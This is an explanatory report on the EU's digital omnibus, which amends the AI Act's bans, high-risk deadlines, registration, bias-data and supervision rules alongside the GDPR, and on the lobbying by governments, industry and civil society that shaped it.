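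The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish depictions or minor edits, such as brightening an existing picture. The ban on child sexual abuse material allows police work and the testing of a system's safeguards.

The hardest question will be which safeguards are enough. According to the recitals, they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This test will become stricter as the technology improves. Developers of open-source models may find it hardest to meet, because anyone can modify their models. Under the recitals, however, what a developer can reasonably do about misuse depends partly on how it released the system.

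### Registration, bias and staff training

On several points, the adopted text is closer than the Commission's proposal to the joint opinion of the EDPB and EDPS. The two bodies probably influenced the text, but this is unproven because the law mentions their opinion without attributing any change to it.

A system used in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The developer makes this judgement itself but has to enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration requirement as a disproportionate burden. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) replied that developers would then have an incentive to claim the exemption wrongly "to avoid public scrutiny". They also cited Commission figures showing that at most 1,485 companies would save €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total.

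The legislators kept registration but shortened the form. Developers must still name the condition on which they rely, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. The regulators had valued registration partly because it let the public see on what grounds a developer claimed the exemption, so they got only some of what they wanted.

They had more success on bias. To find out whether its software ranks applicants from ethnic minorities lower, the recruitment company may need data on ethnicity, which is special-category data. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data where "strictly necessary". The Commission wanted to extend this permission to all AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them, while lowering the test to "necessary". The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle but wanted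 to keep the stricter test and limit the permission to serious cases.

The adopted law restores the strict necessity requirement for everyone. Outside the high-risk duties, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Organisations may use the data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. They may not pass the data on and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. This permission is separate from the data omnibus's provisions on training AI, and much narrower.

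The dispute over staff training ended in a compromise. The original AI Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to replace this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training, but the EDPB and EDPS opposed the change. The adopted law requires companies to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level.

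### Relief for smaller companies and manufacturers

The original AI Act already gave SMEs some relief, and the omnibus extends much of it to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the SME category. These companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation and adapt their quality management to their size. They also face lower maximum fines, except for violating the Act's bans. The Commission had wanted a lower maximum for those violations too. The EDPB and EDPS objected that a company's headcount is a poor guide to the harm its AI can do, since a small firm's software may assess millions of people. The legislators kept the relief, though the law still requires the same rigour and level of protection in quality management.

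The omnibus treats machinery separately, which the Commission had not proposed. Suppose a factory robot uses AI to stop when a worker's hand comes too close. Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer would have had to follow both that law and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The omnibus exempts machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties and requires the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The manufacturer would then have one main rulebook, but the level of protection would depend on how faithfully the Commission transfers the requirements.

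For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already protects people equally well. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The omnibus also reduces the overlap between the impact assessments under the GDPR and the AI Act. An organisation can now refer to its data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in its fundamental rights assessment, but it still has to complete both.

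### The AI Office and sandboxes

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is now also the sole supervisor of many systems built on them. If one company or group develops both the model and the chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office supervises the chatbot. It also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible in areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They would also supervise the recruitment company if it built its software on another company's model.

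The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. To force a company to cooperate, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission had wanted to define these powers later in an implementing act, but the legislators wrote them into the law.

The EDPB and EDPS saw advantages in central supervision but feared that national authorities would be powerless if the AI Office chose not to act. The adopted law lets a national authority send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. The national authority still cannot act in the Office's place. How well this works will depend largely on staffing. The Commission estimated that it needed 53 full-time posts for its new tasks and could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. The law promises adequate resources but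 leaves the amount to the EU budget.

The AI Office may also run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. National sandboxes have an extra year to open, so their new deadline falls only four months before the Annex III duties start. That may leave a small company little time to test its system under supervision first.

### Whether the delay was necessary

Supporters of the delay argue that companies cannot meet the high-risk duties without standards, which is convincing for some systems but exaggerated for others. Where the AI Act requires an outside assessment, an approved body must carry it out, and many of these bodies were not in place. Among Annex III systems, however, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessment. The recruitment company assesses its own software. It could have documented the system, checked its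 training data and arranged human oversight from August 2026, though at greater cost and with less certainty of satisfying the authorities.

The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of the reasons for delay were "at least partially objective". They suggested keeping the original date for certain duties, such as those on transparency. The legislators instead postponed almost all the high-risk duties together. A single start date is simpler for companies, which would otherwise have to revise their compliance work once the standards were ready. But the Commission had not shown that every duty depended on a standard, and a staggered start would have shortened the gap in protection.

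A job applicant whom the software rejects in 2027 can still rely on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law. However, until December 2027 the AI Act will not require the software's developer to check the training data for bias, although the developer may use special-category data to do so. Nor will the Act require the developer to design the software to keep records that could help the applicant prove discrimination.

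## How opinion in the EU shifted and how civil society responded

In September 2024 the AI Act had only just become law, and the Commission's evaluation of the GDPR that year had not called for large-scale reform. Fourteen months later the Commission proposed amending both. In between, a growing number of governments and companies asked for a delay to the AI Act, and the Commission first refused, then agreed. Far fewer governments wanted to rewrite the GDPR. The evidence for a shift covers only politicians, officials and companies, and there is no comparable evidence on whether the wider public changed its mind.

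### From Draghi's report to the first cuts

The Commission published its Competitiveness Compass, an economic strategy, on 29 January 2025. In it, the Commission promised to cut administrative costs by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for SMEs, as the law firm CMS reported in *European Commission publishes update on Omnibus Regulation*. Draghi had wanted cuts of up to 50% for SMEs.

Two weeks later the Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 bill that would have helped people suing over harm caused by AI. It cited "no foreseeable agreement" in its work programme of 11 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised Europe's AI rules at a summit in Paris, so many suspected American pressure. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that US opposition may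 have played a part but says the bill's prospects were already poor.

In May 2025 the Commission proposed its first relaxation of the GDPR under this programme. The proposal would reduce record-keeping for organisations with fewer than 750 employees, whereas the existing exemption covers only those with fewer than 250. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, the EDPB and EDPS supported lighter record-keeping as long as it did not weaken fundamental rights.

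### The calls to delay the AI Act

Governments began asking for a delay to the AI Act three months before Draghi did. Poland suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June 2025, and Czechia wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that month that the EU must not rule out postponing parts of the law if the standards were late. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, then became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He found it confusing that the law would take effect without common standards.

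On 3 July the heads of 46 companies, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused. IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting* reports that as late as 22 September, Commission director Yvo Volman told a committee of Parliament that a full pause was "not on the table", but that he did not rule out a partial one when members asked.

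France and Germany settled the matter politically by backing a one-year delay of the high-risk rules. *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that France's digital minister stated both governments' support at a summit in Berlin on 18 November. The Commission proposed a delay the next day. The companies got only part of what they had asked for, because the AI omnibus postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

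### Governments and parties on the GDPR

Shortly before the launch, noyb published a leaked Council document in which nine governments gave their positions on changing the GDPR. Only Germany wanted to reopen it broadly. Czechia, Finland and Poland asked for targeted changes, while Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia opposed reopening the law. Estonia and Austria thought it needed no further amendments for the time being, according to Agence Europe's *Germany is only member country determined to see European Commission reopen GDPR*. The document suggests that the Commission went further than most of these governments had asked.

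Some governments supported reform but not this bill. Germany, the strongest supporter of reform, voted against the Council's mandate in October 2026. Tar and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU states divided over GDPR scope in simplification package* that in January the Netherlands and Finland had wanted to split the package so that disputes over personal data and cookies would not delay the rest. By June, 13 governments wanted to deal with cookies in a separate law.

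In Parliament, the centre-left S&D, the liberal Renew group and the Greens protested after a draft leaked in November 2025. Five Renew members, including the group's chair, Valérie Hayer, asked the Commission to withdraw any parts that conflicted with fundamental rights. Stieffatre's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* reports that they were most worried about new exceptions for special-category data. At a committee hearing on 26 January 2026, almost all groups criticised the proposals. Even Axel Voss, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), doubted that the draft would bring legal certainty and warned against haste, according to Ermert's report for heise online.

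### What drove the shift

Missing standards best explain the AI Act delay. Virkkunen and Kristersson both gave this reason in June 2025, and the standards were late. But missing standards cannot explain the GDPR proposals, because the GDPR had applied for seven years without depending on such standards.

Draghi's influence is easier to see on the GDPR than on the AI Act, where he joined a campaign for delay that was already under way. Andrews reports in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* that at the January hearing Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, named Draghi's report as a driving force and stressed that the Commission had listened to European businesses. The report gave the Commission a respected authority to cite. However, it did not propose redefining personal data, so it cannot account for the most disputed change.

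Michael McNamara, an Irish Renew member who led work on the AI bill, argued at the hearing that many of the changes mirrored the requests of American technology companies. Meta had asked for a pause in enforcing the AI Act and a sweeping reform of data protection law. The overlap is evidence of influence but not proof, because European companies wanted some of the same things. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish member, asked the Commission for records of how it had reached its decisions, which would be the right way to settle the question.

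Pressure from the US government is the hardest factor to assess. Vance's criticism was public, and Donald Trump threatened tariffs over the EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The timing is consistent with US influence, but no published document links the pressure to a particular article of either bill. The pressure may have made European leaders more willing to do what their own companies were already asking for.

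### The dispute over the evidence

The Commission's estimate of around €5 billion in savings by 2029, which news reports such as Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) repeat, is hard to derive from its other figure of at least €1 billion a year. At exactly that rate, reaching €5 billion would take five years:

€5 billion ÷ €1 billion a year = 5 years

The data omnibus cannot take effect before 2027, which leaves at most three years until the end of 2029. Reaching the total would therefore require larger annual savings or substantial one-off savings. For at least one measure, ending the registration of exempted AI systems, the Commission calculated savings of €148,500 by multiplying the number of companies by an assumed saving for each. This method can give a fair estimate of paperwork savings, but it leaves out what people lose if a company no longer has to answer them.

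A full impact assessment would have weighed the savings against those losses and considered other ways to achieve the same savings. The Commission did not carry one out, arguing that its changes were targeted. That argument is reasonable for the extra 24 hours to report a data breach but not for the new definition of personal data. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė distinguish administrative simplification from changes to people's safeguards, and the package contains both. Business federations described the new definition and other GDPR changes as the most meaningful simplification in the package, which suggests that these changes were not minor.

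The Commission held a public call for evidence from 16 September to 14 October 2025. The European Parliament's page *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the call's subjects, among them cookies, incident reporting and the AI Act, but does not mention the definition of personal data. The European Ombudsman had found maladministration in the Commission's handling of earlier simplification bills. In *By invitation only* (2026), Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues at the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU warn that the Commission's planned new rules would let a single commissioner waive consultation. Their study covers the sustainability reporting omnibus, so it supports concern about the Commission's methods but does not prove that companies captured the digital package.

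### What civil society did

Digital rights groups began campaigning before the Commission published the package. noyb issued an analysis of the leaked draft and an open letter. More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions called for an end to attempts to reopen the GDPR, the ePrivacy rules and the AI Act, warning of the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. When the Commission presented the package, noyb called it the biggest attack on privacy rights in years. EDRi wanted legislators to reject the package. In *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text*, from March 2026, it opposed even new recitals on the definition of personal data.

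Trade unions were concerned more specifically that the Commission's proposal would let companies refuse GDPR access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights, as Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus*. The institute is close to the unions, but the concern is sound, because a driver who asks why an app cut their pay probably wants the data for a dispute with the company.

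On 19 November 2026, a year after the launch, a coalition of civil society groups, consumer associations, unions, academics and some companies urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. In their statement, which the French human rights league published as *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), they called the race for AI data a pretext for weaker rules. They also argued that changing settled legal concepts would add complexity and uncertainty. This argument addresses the Commission's own aim of saving companies money, since a simplification that starts years of litigation would not save them much.

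### What business wanted

Employers' federations from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden welcomed the GDPR proposals in March 2026. They and others grew unhappy as the Council removed those proposals. In *EU Member States and Policymakers Must Not Undermine the Ambition*, the software industry group BSA and 21 other associations urged governments to keep the Commission's definition of personal data and its rules on AI training. Eleven national federations called the Council's text of 18 June "unacceptable" in *Stop the Council Compromise on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They argued that start-ups and SMEs needed predictable rules, and that companies found it nearly impossible to use special-category data for AI even after removing most identifying details.

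Many associations also thought the Commission had been too timid. In *Europe should not rush weak solutions and miss out on real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE and some 30 other groups wrote that the package failed to harmonise the deadlines and thresholds for reporting cyberattacks. That objection has merit, but the groups misquoted Draghi on the cost of GDPR compliance, giving it as "over €10 million" per large organisation when his report had said up to €10 million.

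Businesses disagreed on cookies. In a letter printed in Advanced Television's *Concern expressed over EU Digital Omnibus* (2026), media industry groups asked ministers to reject the new consent rules, including the browser signals, arguing that these would add requirements instead of removing them. The eleven federations agreed that deleting the signals improved the bill, but also wanted companies to have wider access to data on users' devices without consent.

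DIGITALEUROPE asked the Council to take more time, pointing out that Parliament would not have a position before February 2027. At the end of June the Council took the bill off its agenda after Germany, Czechia, Italy, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Portugal and Austria asked to postpone it. AAVIT, the Czech technology association, welcomed this as a limited but tangible success for the campaign. But the governments also had their own reasons. Germany, Italy, Portugal and Austria wanted stronger protection of trade secrets.

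The extra time benefited industry, since the Council's September draft restored rules on pseudonymised data and AI training. But businesses and trade bodies had complained to Politico in July that the wider simplification drive was too slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*).

### The rapporteurs and Parliament's delay

Two rapporteurs share Parliament's work on the data omnibus. Aura Salla, a Finnish EPP member, represents the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian S&D member, represents the civil liberties committee. Salla had publicly favoured reopening the GDPR. Kaljurand said on 1 July 2026 that the bill should not change the definition of personal data, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

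Salla's appointment was controversial because she had led Meta's EU lobbying from 2020 to 2023. On 25 February 2026, seven organisations, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, asked the industry committee to withdraw it. Their letter, *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026), noted that Meta had paid or faced €2.6 billion in GDPR fines over five years and objected that Salla had not listed her former job as a potential conflict of interest in her declaration for the role. According to Table.Media, she denied any bias and said she had filed her transparency declarations correctly.

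Salla stayed in the post. The bill directly affects Meta, her former employer, so the organisations had good reason to want the connection declared, even though a former job does not prove that she acts for the company. She also shares the work with Kaljurand, which limits her influence.

The two rapporteurs presented a draft report on 13 July. Members then tabled 1,840 amendments, and in October noyb graded the more than 1,000 that concerned the GDPR and ePrivacy. Its score is the number of amendments that would increase privacy minus the number that would reduce it. The figures below come from the *Data Privacy Ranking* on its GDPR-OMNIBUS website. The last column shows the percentage of amendments counted in the score that would reduce privacy.

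| Party group | Less privacy | More privacy | Score | Share reducing privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 248 | 24 | −224 | 91% |
| ECR (conservative) | 89 | 25 | −64 | 78% |
| Patriots (far right) | 49 | 24 | −25 | 67% |
| Renew (liberal) | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| S&D (centre-left) | 25 | 37 | +12 | 40% |
| The Left | 12 | 24 | +12 | 33% |
| Greens/EFA | 8 | 25 | +17 | 24% |

Salla's own score was −35. The scores exaggerate the gap between groups, because a large group that tables many amendments can end up much further from zero, but the shares put the groups in nearly the same order. A bigger weakness is that noyb, which campaigns against the bill, decides what counts as a loss of privacy and gives minor and major changes the same weight. noyb's *Ranking* also presents members as fighting either for privacy or for Big Tech, so it has no category for a member who wants lighter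 rules for a hospital or a small firm. The ranking is a useful guide to which way the groups lean, but not to members' motives.

Parliament planned a committee vote in time to adopt its position by February 2027, but that date is now in doubt. On 7 December 2026 the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that Parliament had paused its talks because of divisions within the EPP. If its account is right, the EPP, which tabled the most amendments against existing protections, has not yet agreed on how far to go. The federation wants more far-reaching simplification and published seven amendments with its Nordic counterparts at the same time.

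### What the opposition achieved

The clearest success for the bill's critics came before the Commission presented it. The leaked draft would have limited special-category data to information that directly reveals, for example, a person's religion or health, so visits to a clinic's website would no longer have counted. The Commission dropped this change after civil society and three party groups objected, although it has not said that the objections were the reason.

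The Council's removal of the new definition in February 2026 is harder to credit to campaigners. The EDPB and EDPS opposed the definition too, and governments such as Austria and Estonia had been against reopening the GDPR from the start. The gain was also partial, because the October mandate contains a similar rule for pseudonymised data. Campaigners lost the browser signals, the one proposal they had welcomed, and failed to stop the AI Act delay or get Salla replaced. They still have an ally in Kaljurand, who will help negotiate the definition with the Council if Parliament agrees on a position.
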